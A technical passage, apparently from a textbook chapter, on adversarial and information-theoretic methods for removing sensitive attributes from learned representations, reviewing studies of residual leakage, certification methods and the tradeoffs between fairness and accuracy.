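Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why the attacker has to be a new classifier. Their encoder was a recurrent network that read a tweet word by word. The task was to predict either the tweet's sentiment, labeled from the emojis it had contained, or whether it mentioned another user. S was race in the DIAL tweets, which Akbari and colleagues also used, and gender or age in another collection of tweets from 436 users. Each training set had about 160,000 tweets, and guessing was right half the time for every label.

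They then added an adversary with gradient reversal. After 50 passes through the data for sentiment and race, an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0% accuracy. The adversary's own accuracy was 49.0%, which alone would have suggested complete removal. The table gives the attackers' accuracy for all four combinations. The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in each.

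| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, encoder trained without an adversary | Attacker's accuracy, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage about race in the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the leakage about gender.

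Testing on the same tweets favoured the encoder, which had been trained to hide race in them. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the rest. These attackers still predicted race with 62.2% accuracy, so the encoder had not simply memorised how to clean its training data.

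One likely reason for the gap is that the adversary has to learn from codes that keep changing, as in Subramanian and colleagues' Fader-like text model. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words also contribute, because training seldom updates their vectors. Tweets that attackers classified consistently did contain rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed. But most of the leakage came from the recurrent layer. Attackers reached 67.8% accuracy when the recurrent layer of a leaky encoder was combined with the word vectors of a well-guarded one, and 59.3% with the reverse combination.

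Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Increasing the adversary from the standard 300 hidden units to 8,000 reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%, but no increase in size reduced it on race. When the adversary had 5,000 units, the attacker predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly better than with no adversary. Raising the adversary's weight λ to 5 stopped the encoder from learning sentiment. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the leakage of race to 54.8%, the best result for that task, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task.

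When Elazar and Goldberg trained on data where race and sentiment were correlated, larger adversaries made the leakage worse. On balanced test data, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% with the standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% with larger ones. Using five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

### What 63% per tweet adds up to

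An accuracy of 63.1% may seem harmless, since the attacker is wrong about more than one tweet in three. But people rarely write only one tweet. Suppose an attacker has the codes of 25 tweets by one author, predicts the author's race from each, and takes the majority. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least 13 predictions are right is

Σ C(25, k) · 0.631ᵏ · 0.369²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.91, summed from k = 13 to 25.

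If an attacker guesses the attribute correctly from 56.0% of single tweets, a majority vote over 25 of a person's tweets is right about 73% of the time, and a vote over about 125 is right 91% of the time. At 54.8%, the best result with five adversaries, reaching 91% takes about 200 tweets. Reducing the leakage therefore raises the number of tweets an attacker needs, but does not protect someone who tweets a lot.

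The errors are probably not independent. An author who never uses dialect may be misclassified in every tweet, and a majority vote cannot correct that. But a simple vote also ignores how confident each prediction is. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten encoders and ten attackers. For 946 of the roughly 10,000 test tweets, at least nine attackers made the same prediction, which was correct for 776 of them, or 82%. An attacker that gives more weight to such tweets could do better than the simple vote. The best way to find out is to test the attacker on the same data a recipient will hold, which may be all of a person's tweets.

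### Attributes that nobody thought to remove

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) ran similar tests on images, health records and text, comparing an adversary with the information penalty of Moyer and colleagues. Their attacker had the same architecture as the adversary. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Attribute | Majority guess | No removal | Adversary | Information penalty |
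|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Age range | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Scenes | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Tweets | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | not tested |
| Yelp reviews | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | not tested |
| Photo albums | Whether two faces are from the same photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

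An accuracy of 53.3% for race is 11 percentage points above the majority guess. An attacker's 30.2% accuracy at picking the right person out of 500 is more than twenty times the majority guess, even though the FaceScrub encoder had only learned to tell men from women.

The information penalty came close to full removal for scenes, and lowered accuracy at telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones by less than two points. On the photo albums, the adversary nearly hid which faces came from the same photo, but accuracy at the main task, recognising people, fell from 77% to 52%. On tweets, it reduced accuracy at predicting the author's age group from 76% to 58% and still left most of the leakage. Increasing the adversary's weight did not help, and on UTKFace and Yelp the attacker's accuracy went up.

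Like Moyer and colleagues, Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than Xie and colleagues had reported. They attribute the difference to Xie and colleagues' attacker, a logistic regression that was weaker than the network the encoder was trained against.

They also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races. An attacker identified race from the codes with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost as well as when the classifier had trained on all four. Adversarial training could not have prevented this, because an adversary has nothing to learn when the training data contains only one race. The developer would first have to collect and label faces of other races. A test for leakage therefore has to cover the people whose data the encoder will process, who may differ from the people in its training set.

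Training an attacker directly on the codes does not always show how much of the attribute can be recovered. Song and Shmatikov first learned a transformation that made the censored codes resemble those of a network trained to recognise the attribute, and then attacked the transformed codes. For codes censored with an adversary, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 53% to 59% for race and from 30% to 40% for identity. The gains were mostly smaller for codes censored with an information penalty. Transforming a code cannot add information about the person it came from, so the censored codes must already have contained information that the ordinary attacker failed to use.

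### Can a deterministic network remove information at all?

Cerrato and colleagues offer a more fundamental explanation for these failures. A layer of a neural network computes σ(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b a vector, and σ a function applied to each number. If the layer is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, someone could in principle work back from the output to the input. The output then contains everything the input did, so

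I(Z;S) = I(X;S).

The theorem states that this holds for every layer of a deterministic network if the activation function σ is one-to-one, as tanh and sigmoid are. Training could then not remove any information about S.

But the theorem needs a stronger assumption. Cerrato and colleagues write that different inputs always receive different codes, even when the code has fewer numbers than the input. That is false for continuous inputs, because the matrix A can map different inputs to the same code. For example, the layer tanh(x₁ + x₂) gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), although tanh is one-to-one. Whenever a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the input can change in some direction without affecting the output. LEACE and INLP are deterministic and remove information in this way.

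The theorem is more relevant to tables of categories and whole numbers. The layer tanh(x₁ + √2·x₂) also turns two numbers into one, but no two pairs of whole numbers give the same result. Most choices of weights behave like this, so a narrow layer will usually keep all the distinct rows of a census table distinct unless something forces it to merge them. Even when the rows stay distinct, the theorem doesn't show how easily an attacker can extract the information, since two groups' codes might differ only in the tenth decimal place.

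Cerrato and colleagues list several exceptions to the theorem. The common function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so it is not one-to-one. Computer rounding, adding noise to the code, and restricting the code to a few values also destroy information.

They tested eight methods on six datasets. For each code, they ran AutoML, which automatically searches over classifier types and settings, to find the best attacker. They trained about 225,000 models and ran 110,000 AutoML fits. Four methods used noisy or quantised codes, including the variational fair autoencoder and the method of Moyer and colleagues. With a strong enough penalty, the attackers' accuracy on these codes approached that of always guessing the majority class. The other four methods, including an adversarial classifier and one with an MMD penalty, were deterministic, and their codes still revealed S at many or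 all penalty strengths.

One method encodes data in units that are turned on or off at random, with learned probabilities. Cerrato and colleagues also tested a version without the randomness, and its codes were among those that came close to hiding S. Restricting a code to a few values can therefore nearly hide S without noise.

The theorem probably does not explain all the failures. When Cerrato and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the adversarial classifier, so that the theorem no longer applied, the attribute could still be recovered from the codes. A weak adversary, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, is at least as plausible a cause. The methods also used different penalties, so the study does not isolate the effect of noise.

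Fair decisions were a poor indicator of whether the codes still contained the attribute. On COMPAS, a dataset about people who had been arrested, the adversarial classifier had the best combination of accuracy and equal treatment, yet AutoML could still predict ethnicity from its codes. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when S and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y badly will also tend to treat the groups alike. Its decisions can therefore look fair even when the encoder has removed very little information about S.

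### Vectors stored by language-model systems

A system built on a language model may store the model's internal vectors for search or monitoring, even when few people are allowed to see the original documents. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested what such vectors reveal about hospital patients. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise hospital stays and used gradient reversal to remove the patient's recorded race from the vector for the last input token (a word or part of a word). They also examined the average of the vectors for all input tokens, which systems often use for search.

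The test followed most of the steps above. Liu and colleagues kept each patient's records on one side of the split and made five racial groups equally common, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. They trained both a linear attacker and a neural network, and computed confidence intervals by resampling patients.

On the last-token vector, the linear attacker was right 20.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 21.9%), and the neural network was right 20.6% of the time. On the averaged vector from the same model, the linear attacker reached about 32%, probably because averaging collects small clues from the whole document. When Liu and colleagues applied the adversary to the averaged vector instead, the lowest accuracy they achieved was still 30.8%. An attribute removed from one vector may therefore still be recoverable from others that a system might store.

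The success on the last-token vector was also smaller than it sounds, because the attackers could recover little from that vector even without the adversary, reaching 23.0% and 21.9%. Liu and colleagues had used validation data to choose the model from training step 1,200, but by step 2,000 both attackers were back at about 23%. A developer therefore has to test the exact version that will be used and repeat the test after any further training.

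The finished summaries revealed more about the patient's race than the protected vector did. A classifier identified race from the summaries 29.9% of the time and did about as well on summaries written by clinicians. Protecting the vector helps only if its recipients do not also see the text.

### Pruning as a remedy

In *CutClean*, Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues (2026) try to reduce leakage by pruning, or deleting parts of a trained network. They attach a linear classifier for S to each block of layers. Training penalises an estimate of the mutual information between these classifiers' outputs and S, so making the classifiers reliably wrong does not lower the penalty. The method then deletes the channels with the smallest weights, briefly retrains the network, and keeps the most accurate version whose last linear classifier stays below a chosen limit on validation data. The table gives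 results on balanced test data.

| Task | Private attribute | Task accuracy, before → after | Linear classifier's accuracy on S, before → after | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair | Sensitive attribute of the face | 91.8% → 90.3% | 87.6% → 62.7% | 60% |
| Heavy make-up | Sensitive attribute of the face | 77.7% → 73.1% | 80.3% → 64.4% | 30% |
| Type of bird | Background | 88.8% → 86.6% | 89.0% → 64.6% | 20% |
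| Object in a small image | Kind of image corruption | 84.2% → 81.4% | 62.9% → 13.3% | 10% |

Magliolo and colleagues set the limit at 65% accuracy for the first three tasks, and the results are just below it. Guessing would be right half the time on these tasks, so this is substantial leakage, comparable to what Elazar and Goldberg warned about. Only the last result is close to chance, which is 10% for that task.

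Pruning seems to have contributed little. The penalty alone had already reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 14.6% on validation data for image corruptions and to 69.2% for backgrounds. Pruning mainly made the networks smaller without undoing the penalty's effect.

The test is also weak because it measures leakage with the same linear classifiers the encoder was trained against. Magliolo and colleagues report no results for nonlinear classifiers, which might recover considerably more of the attribute.

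### Why failed attackers cannot prove independence

When better attackers fail to recover S from Z, a developer can be more confident that S has been removed. But each attacker gives only a lower bound on leakage, so no number of failed attacks can prove that Z is independent of S.

For example, suppose a code takes one of a million equally common values, and a separate coin flip decided in advance whether each value would be used for people with glasses or people without. The code then determines S completely, and someone with the full list of assignments could recover S every time. An attacker with 10,000 labelled examples has seen only about 1% of the values and has to guess for the rest, so its accuracy is about 50.5%. A more sophisticated attacker with the same examples would do no better, because the values it has seen contain no information about the others.

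A trained encoder is unlikely to produce such a code by chance, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the codes. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves this for continuous codes. The best possible attacker has a balanced accuracy of ½ + ½d, where d is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of having a code in any one set. Suppose a procedure takes samples from both groups and returns an upper limit on d that is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distributions. For continuous codes, it must return 1, the largest possible value, at least 95% of the time, even if the two groups have the same distribution. A procedure that ignored the data and returned 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest would be just as good.

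The reason is similar to the one in the example. In a sample of continuous codes, every value occurs only once, so the data can never exclude the possibility that the two groups have no codes in common. More data do not help, and neither does a shorter code, because the theorem holds even when the code is a single number. Lower limits are easier to get, since one only has to choose a set of codes, as an attacker does, and count how often each group's codes fall in it.

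Estimating d without a guarantee is not much easier in the worst case. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) cites an older result about the error rate of the best possible classifier, which lies between 0 and ½ when the groups are equally common. For any sample size and any estimation method, there are distributions for which the estimate of this rate is wrong by almost ¼ on average. In the worst case, then, no method does much better than always answering ¼, which is never wrong by more than ¼.

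Computers store codes with limited precision, so no code is strictly continuous, but this rarely helps in estimating d. According to Hore and Barber, a consistent estimate of d for codes with K possible values needs many more than K/log K examples, and a code of 128 numbers of 32 bits each has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values.

### What a certificate needs

A developer who wants an upper limit on leakage therefore has to restrict the codes. Adding noise is one way. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the code. If no code is longer than r before the noise, a suitable attacker trained on n₀ and n₁ examples from the two groups comes, on average, within

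2 · exp(r²/2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

of the best possible value d, whatever the data. With 5,000 examples per group and σ = r, this is 0.09, so the attacker's result is a good guide to the worst case. With σ = r/4, the formula gives 169, which is useless because d cannot exceed 1. The noise therefore has to be large. A code of 512 numbers that each vary by about 1 has a length of about 23, so σ = r would bury each number in noise 23 times its own size.

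Hore and Barber likewise obtain valid upper limits by adding the same kind of noise to both groups' codes before comparing them. These limits apply only to the noisy codes, so if the developer releases the originals, a recipient may find differences that the noise had hidden.

The other way is to allow only a few different codes. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree as the encoder. The tree sorts people into k cells based on their data, and everyone in a cell receives the same code. Training favours cells in which people have the same label Y but the two groups are evenly mixed.

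With so few codes, the best attacker is easy to describe: for each cell, it guesses the group that is more likely to be in that cell. Its balanced accuracy is

½ · Σ max[P(cell i | S = 0), P(cell i | S = 1)],

summed over the cells. Jovanović and colleagues estimate the make-up of each cell from people the tree did not train on and replace each estimate with an upper confidence limit. They also allow for uncertainty about the sizes of the groups and cells. If U is the resulting limit on the best attacker's balanced accuracy, then 2U − 1 is a limit on d. By the same argument as for LAFTR, it also limits the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions for every classifier that anyone could build on the codes.

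Suppose two cells are equally common, two groups are equal in size, and each cell is 60% one group and 40% the other, so the true value of d is 0.2. With 1,000 held-out people in each cell, a 99% upper limit on the larger group's share is about 64%, which gives a certificate of about 0.27. With 100 people per cell, the limit is 71% and the certificate is about 0.42. Both certificates ignore the smaller corrections. More data tighten the certificate, while more cells preserve more detail but leave fewer people in each.

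Jovanović and colleagues examined one set of codes for health records, with age as S. A neural network trained on the codes had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 percentage points between the age groups. The certificate guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that no classifier could have a gap above 39.1 points, so no attacker could predict the age group with a balanced accuracy above 69.6%. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the codes, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some were clearly more unfair than the original network, but all had gaps below the certified limit.

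A valid certificate can still allow a large gap. When Jovanović and colleagues chose codes for some new prediction tasks by requiring a measured gap of at most 20 points, the certified limits ranged from 48 to 73 points. The tree also discards information. Its best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier on the original data, and on the new tasks it often lost more than other methods. Jovanović and colleagues tested the method on tabular data, and a small set of cells could not hold enough detail to rebuild a photograph. The guarantee also assumes that people encoded later come from the same population as the sample.

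*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level in advance. FRG trains an encoder on part of the data, trains an attacker on the encoder's codes, and measures the attacker's gap on the remaining data. If the upper confidence limit on this gap is too high, FRG returns no encoder. In tests on three datasets, FRG kept the gap within the chosen limits, while each of six other methods either exceeded them at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately.

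FRG does not restrict the encoder to a few cells, but its guarantee assumes the attacker is the best possible one. Luo and colleagues approximate that attacker with a trained network. The confidence level therefore covers the error in measuring that network's success on a limited sample, but not the possibility that someone else will train a better attacker.

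## Why the downstream task can lose accuracy

Removing an attribute often makes a code less useful for other predictions. In Song and Shmatikov's tests on photo albums, for example, training against an adversary sharply reduced accuracy at recognising people. Poor training can explain part of such a loss, but two causes would remain even with ideal networks and unlimited data. One is that S and Y share information, so an encoder cannot remove all of S without losing some of Y. The other is that training preserved a property of the input that the task does not depend on, such as the general look of a picture. This second cause can reduce accuracy even when no attribute is removed.

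### Different base rates force errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors caused by removing information that Y shares with the group. Suppose Y is whether a person has a disease, and its base rates are 60% in group A and 30% in group B. If a classifier's predictions of Y are independent of the group, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 30 percentage points, the difference between the base rates.

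1. Let p be a group's base rate and r the share of the group that the classifier calls ill. Let m be the share of the group who are ill but missed, and f the share who are healthy but called ill. Then r = p − m + f.
2. The group's error rate is m + f. This is at least as large as the difference between m and f, which by the first step equals |p − r|.
3. If predictions are independent of the group, r is the same in both groups. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |0.6 − r| + |0.3 − r|.
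4. These are the distances from r to two points on a line, and they cannot add up to less than the distance between the points, which is 0.3.

Every prediction made from an invariant code is independent of S, so the limit applies to every classifier that uses only such a code, regardless of the quality of the encoder or the size of the training set. At least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. The table shows the lowest possible errors for several values of r.

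| Share called ill in both groups | Error in group A | Error in group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 50 points |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30 points |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 50 points |

An encoder given everyone's diagnosis and group could reach these figures with a one-bit code. If the code marks the same share of each group as ill, and that share is between 30% and 60%, the two groups' error rates add up to 30 percentage points. At 45%, the code must mark a quarter of the ill people in group A as healthy and some healthy people in group B as ill.

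The limit gives the groups equal weight, while overall accuracy weights them by size. If group A makes up 80% of the population, the lowest possible overall error is 6%, which a classifier reaches by predicting that 60% of each group is ill. Its predictions are then correct for everyone in group A and wrong for 30% of group B. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would see a small loss and miss that all the errors are in the smaller group.

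Each code is equally common in both groups, but the disease is more common in group A. The probability of disease given the code must therefore be, on average, 30 percentage points higher in group A. A classifier that receives only the code cannot account for this difference, so the errors are unavoidable.

If S is only partly removed, the minimum total error is lower. Zhao and Gordon showed that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates minus the difference between their rates of positive predictions. The second difference cannot exceed d, the largest difference between the groups' probabilities of having a code in any one set. If an ideal attacker has a balanced accuracy of 55%, d is 0.1, so the errors in the example must still add up to at least 20 points. At 65%, d is 0.3 and the minimum falls to zero.

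### What the limit leaves open

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had an income of at least $50,000. The table shows the results as they increased the adversary's weight.

| Weight on the adversary | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of the groups' error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 points | 27.5 points | 15.7% |
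| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 27.8 points | 15.9% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6 points | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5 points | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0 points | 20.1% |

Reducing the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. The theorem allows this because it only sets a lower bound on the errors. That bound is at most 19.7 points, the difference in base rates, and the network without an adversary already made more errors than that. At the highest adversary weight, the errors rose by another 6.5 points while the gap hardly changed. The theorem cannot explain that increase, since its bound rose by only 0.4 points. The strong adversary probably made the encoder discard content that had little to do with gender.

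When the base rates are equal, Y is independent of S and the limit is zero. If the input also determines Y, an encoder can output Y itself and lose no accuracy. *Fair Representation* (2021) likewise finds that a code can be completely fair and keep all the information about the label only when the base rates are equal.

Removal can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose 40% of both groups are ill, and a scan shows the illness perfectly in one group and not at all in the other. An ordinary classifier makes no errors in the first group, but it labels everyone in the second group healthy and is wrong about 40% of them. If both groups must have the same rate of positive predictions, the most accurate option is to label a random 40% of the second group ill, which raises the error there to 48%.

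### How much information an independent code can keep

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, measured the same conflict in bits. They assumed that the input determines both Y and S, each of which has two values. If Δ is the difference between the base rates, the most that a code independent of S can reveal about Y is

H(Y) − Δ · H(S).

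If the groups in the disease example are the same size, H(Y) is 0.99 bits. A code independent of S can keep at most 0.69 of those bits, so it loses at least 0.30.

A code with three values reaches this maximum. In both groups, 30% of people get the value "ill", 40% get "healthy" and 30% get "unclear". The first two values are always correct. Everyone in group A with the value "unclear" is ill, and everyone in group B with that value is healthy. The code is independent of the group, but anyone who knows both the code and the group can work out every diagnosis.

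If the encoder keeps all of Y instead, the code must contain at least I(S;Y) bits of information about the group. In the example this is 0.07 bits, which is enough for an attacker to guess the group correctly 65% of the time. Removing these last 0.07 bits about S therefore also removes 0.30 bits about Y. A developer can keep intermediate amounts of information about S and Y by randomly choosing which of the two codes to use for each person.

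The loss also depends on group sizes. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, H(S) is 0.47 bits and the loss falls to 0.14 bits. As with overall accuracy, the loss is smaller because the errors can fall on the group with few people.

For numerical labels, Zhao, Dan and colleagues measured accuracy by the share of the variance in Y that the code can explain. If knowing the code does not change the expected value of S, this share is at most 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Y and S. With a correlation of 0.5, the code can explain at most three quarters of the variance. This proof also assumes that the input determines both Y and S. A code can reach the limit when suitable features of the input are normally distributed.

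These results describe the best possible code but do not give a practical way to compute it from data. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, derived a formula for the best encoder within a large family of kernel functions. It maximises

(1 − λ) · Dep(Z,Y) − λ · Dep(Z,S),

where Dep is a simplified version of HSIC and λ lies between 0 and 1. Because a formula gives the solution, training cannot get stuck at a poor one. If an adversarial method does worse on the same data, its training is at least partly to blame, and not only the overlap between S and Y.

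Dep adds up squared covariances between the numbers in the code and functions of S, without applying any function to the code. For a binary attribute, it therefore compares only the groups' mean codes. Sadeghi and colleagues justify this simplification by assuming that low-dimensional projections of the data are approximately normal. Without that assumption, a nonlinear attacker could still recover S from a code that scores zero.

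### Removing the attribute within each label class

A developer can avoid the base-rate limit by requiring the code to be independent of S only among people who have the disease, and separately among people who do not. Y itself meets this weaker requirement, so the requirement allows a perfect classifier. LAFTR's version for equalized odds and the variant of INLP that trains within one profession at a time have the same aim.

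Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, trained a separate adversary for each label class. They showed that any classifier built on an ideal code of this kind satisfies equalized odds. Such a classifier could, for example, detect 90% of ill people and raise false alarms for 10% of healthy people in both groups. Its error rate would be 10% in each group, for a total of 20 points, which is impossible when predictions are fully independent of group membership.

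Conditional removal allows predictions to differ between the groups. This classifier predicts illness for 58% of group A and 34% of group B, a gap of 24 points. In general, the gap can be as large as the difference between the base rates, but no larger. The difference in base rates also lets an ideal attacker predict the group from the code with a balanced accuracy of up to 65% in this example. Conditional removal therefore does not suit a developer who has promised to hide the group or to treat both groups at equal rates.

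Equalized odds does not guarantee equal error rates either. If the classifier missed 25% of ill people and raised false alarms for 5% of healthy people in each group, it would be wrong about 17% of group A and 11% of group B, because group A has more ill people. Zhao, Coston and colleagues therefore trained the label predictor on its *balanced error*, which gives equal weight to the two label classes. On the census data, this nearly eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women, which stayed at about 12 percentage points with the other methods. But only about a quarter of the people had a high income, so giving both classes equal weight led to many more errors overall.

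In the COMPAS data, 40.0% of white and 52.9% of Black defendants are recorded as reoffending within two years, so the label classes are almost the same size. The method lost less accuracy on this dataset than the alternatives did. The large loss on the census data therefore came mainly from the balanced error, which a developer can leave out, rather than from conditional removal itself.

Conditional removal also requires labels for Y, and its guarantee covers only Y. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that, apart from trivial cases, no code can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and allow accurate predictions for both. Suppose a code reveals both diabetes and heart disease, and diabetics in group A have heart disease more often than diabetics in group B. If someone used the heart disease predictions to predict diabetes, diabetics in group A would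 get positive predictions more often than those in group B, which violates equalized odds for diabetes.

### Can removal be both effective and harmless?

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argued more broadly against using removal to improve accuracy. They call removal *effective* if ordinary training would have put information about S in the code and removal takes it out. They call it *harmless* if, on the test data, the cleaned code is as informative about Y as the whole input. They argue that removal cannot be both when the test and training data follow the same distribution.

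The argument divides an image into features caused by the disease and features caused by the patient's group.

1. Ordinary training keeps only features that help to predict Y. If it kept group features, they must have added something to the disease features in the training data.
2. A code that is independent of S cannot use group features. If it loses nothing on the test data, group features must add nothing to the disease features there.
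3. Group features cannot both add something and add nothing, so the training and test data must differ.

Jones and Glocker (2025) restated the argument in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* and concluded that removal is "futile" when the goal is accuracy on data like the training data.

The first step describes an ideal network. Real networks often keep information the task does not need, such as glasses and hairstyles in face recognition codes. Removing such information can improve privacy with little loss of accuracy on the task. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a network that is underfitted or trained on too little data may rely on irrelevant group features, and that removing them could then help by restricting what the network learns. They doubt this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

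The second step is not true in general. Suppose the healthy range of a blood value differs between men and women, Y is whether a patient is below the range for their sex, and the same share of men and women are below their range. An encoder needs both the value and the patient's sex to compute Y. But it can output only Y, which is independent of sex, without losing any accuracy in predicting Y, even though ordinary training might have kept both the value and the sex. So the claim that removal can never be both effective and harmless is too strong. Still, adding a requirement cannot raise the best accuracy attainable on data like the training data.

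Jones and colleagues tested adversarial removal on 11 combinations of image collection and S. They used five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, with sex, age, race or skin type as S. When training and test data came from the same unaltered collection, removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in every combination. They also cite several earlier benchmarks that found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

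### When the training correlation is spurious

Removal can help when S predicts Y in the training data but not where people will use the model. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of people from groups A and B, and 90% of group A but 10% of group B are ill. This difference is an accident of how a hospital collected the data, and in the wider population half of each group is ill. A certain sign appears on the scans of 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups.

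In the training data, the group is better evidence than the sign, so the best classifier follows the group whenever the two disagree. This classifier is right 90% of the time in training but only 50% in the wider population. A classifier that uses only the sign is right 80% of the time in both.

Full independence would not produce that better classifier. Because illness and group are closely linked in the training data, the sign appears in 74% of group A and 26% of group B. An encoder that passed on the sign would reveal the group, so the adversary would push it to discard or scramble the sign too. Removing group information within each label class keeps the sign, because it is equally common in both groups among ill people, and likewise among healthy people. This is the case Veitch and colleagues describe in which the label causes the input.

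Jones and colleagues tested three artificial biases in the training data, each affecting half of the ill patients in one group. They blurred these patients' images, deleted the patients, or labelled them healthy, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing group information improved accuracy for the affected group only when the bias was in the images and a classifier could easily recognise the group. It gave little benefit for the other two biases. Deleting patients creates different base rates, as in the example, which may explain why full independence did not help. But removal within each label class showed the same trends, so base rates cannot be the whole explanation.

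For all three biases, the effect of removal depended on how easily a network could recognise the group. Jones and Glocker measured this with the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Removal tended to help the affected group without harming the other when the AUC was high, but substantially reduced accuracy for both groups when it was low.

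A network that can barely recognise the group cannot use it as a shortcut, so removing group information corrects little. In another experiment, Jones and Glocker labelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly only in some of the combinations with an AUC above 0.9. When group features are hard to find, they may also be more closely mixed with signs of disease, and an adversary may remove both. The experiments do not show how much of S remained in the codes, because Jones and colleagues chose the adversary's weight based on the adversary's accuracy and did not report results for new attackers.

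The data alone cannot show whether a correlation is spurious. A disease may be rarer in one group's records because the group is healthier, or because its members see a doctor less often. Both explanations can fit the same records, but a model should use the difference in the first case and ignore it in the second. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem and conclude that every method for reducing bias depends on assumptions about causes, including ethical ones. The assumed cause also determines how to interpret the base-rate theorem. If doctors have overlooked the disease in group B, some predictions that count as errors under the theorem are correct, because the recorded labels are wrong.

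The next section turns to scanners, speakers and other changes of domain, where the correlation between S and Y often changes.

### Keeping the wrong property

The second cause, which is unrelated to S, is training a code to reconstruct the input. The reconstruction loss depends on how much each feature varies, regardless of how much the feature matters to the task. Developers often train this way when the task is unknown, because they assume that a code with a low loss will be useful for most purposes.

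Suppose the input has two independent features, U and V, both normally distributed with mean zero. U has variance 100 and does not affect the label Y. V has variance 1 and determines the label, with Y = 1 when V is positive. The encoder and decoder are both linear, and the encoder may output only one number.

| Code | Squared reconstruction error | Variance kept | Accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
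| Z = U | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| Z = V | 100 | 1% | 100% |

Training for the lowest squared error selects the first code, which keeps 99% of the variance but leaves task accuracy at chance. No later classifier can recover what the encoder discarded. The choice of code also depends on the units. Recording U in units a hundred times larger would reduce its variance to 0.01, and the same training would then keep V instead of U.

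The same thing can happen with small details in images. In a scan of 256 by 256 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the diagnosis might depend on a spot of 8 by 8 pixels that is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. Erasing the spot would remove the evidence for the diagnosis but add only 0.00004 to the mean squared error. Making the whole image 0.01 brighter, which nobody would notice, would add more, 0.0001.

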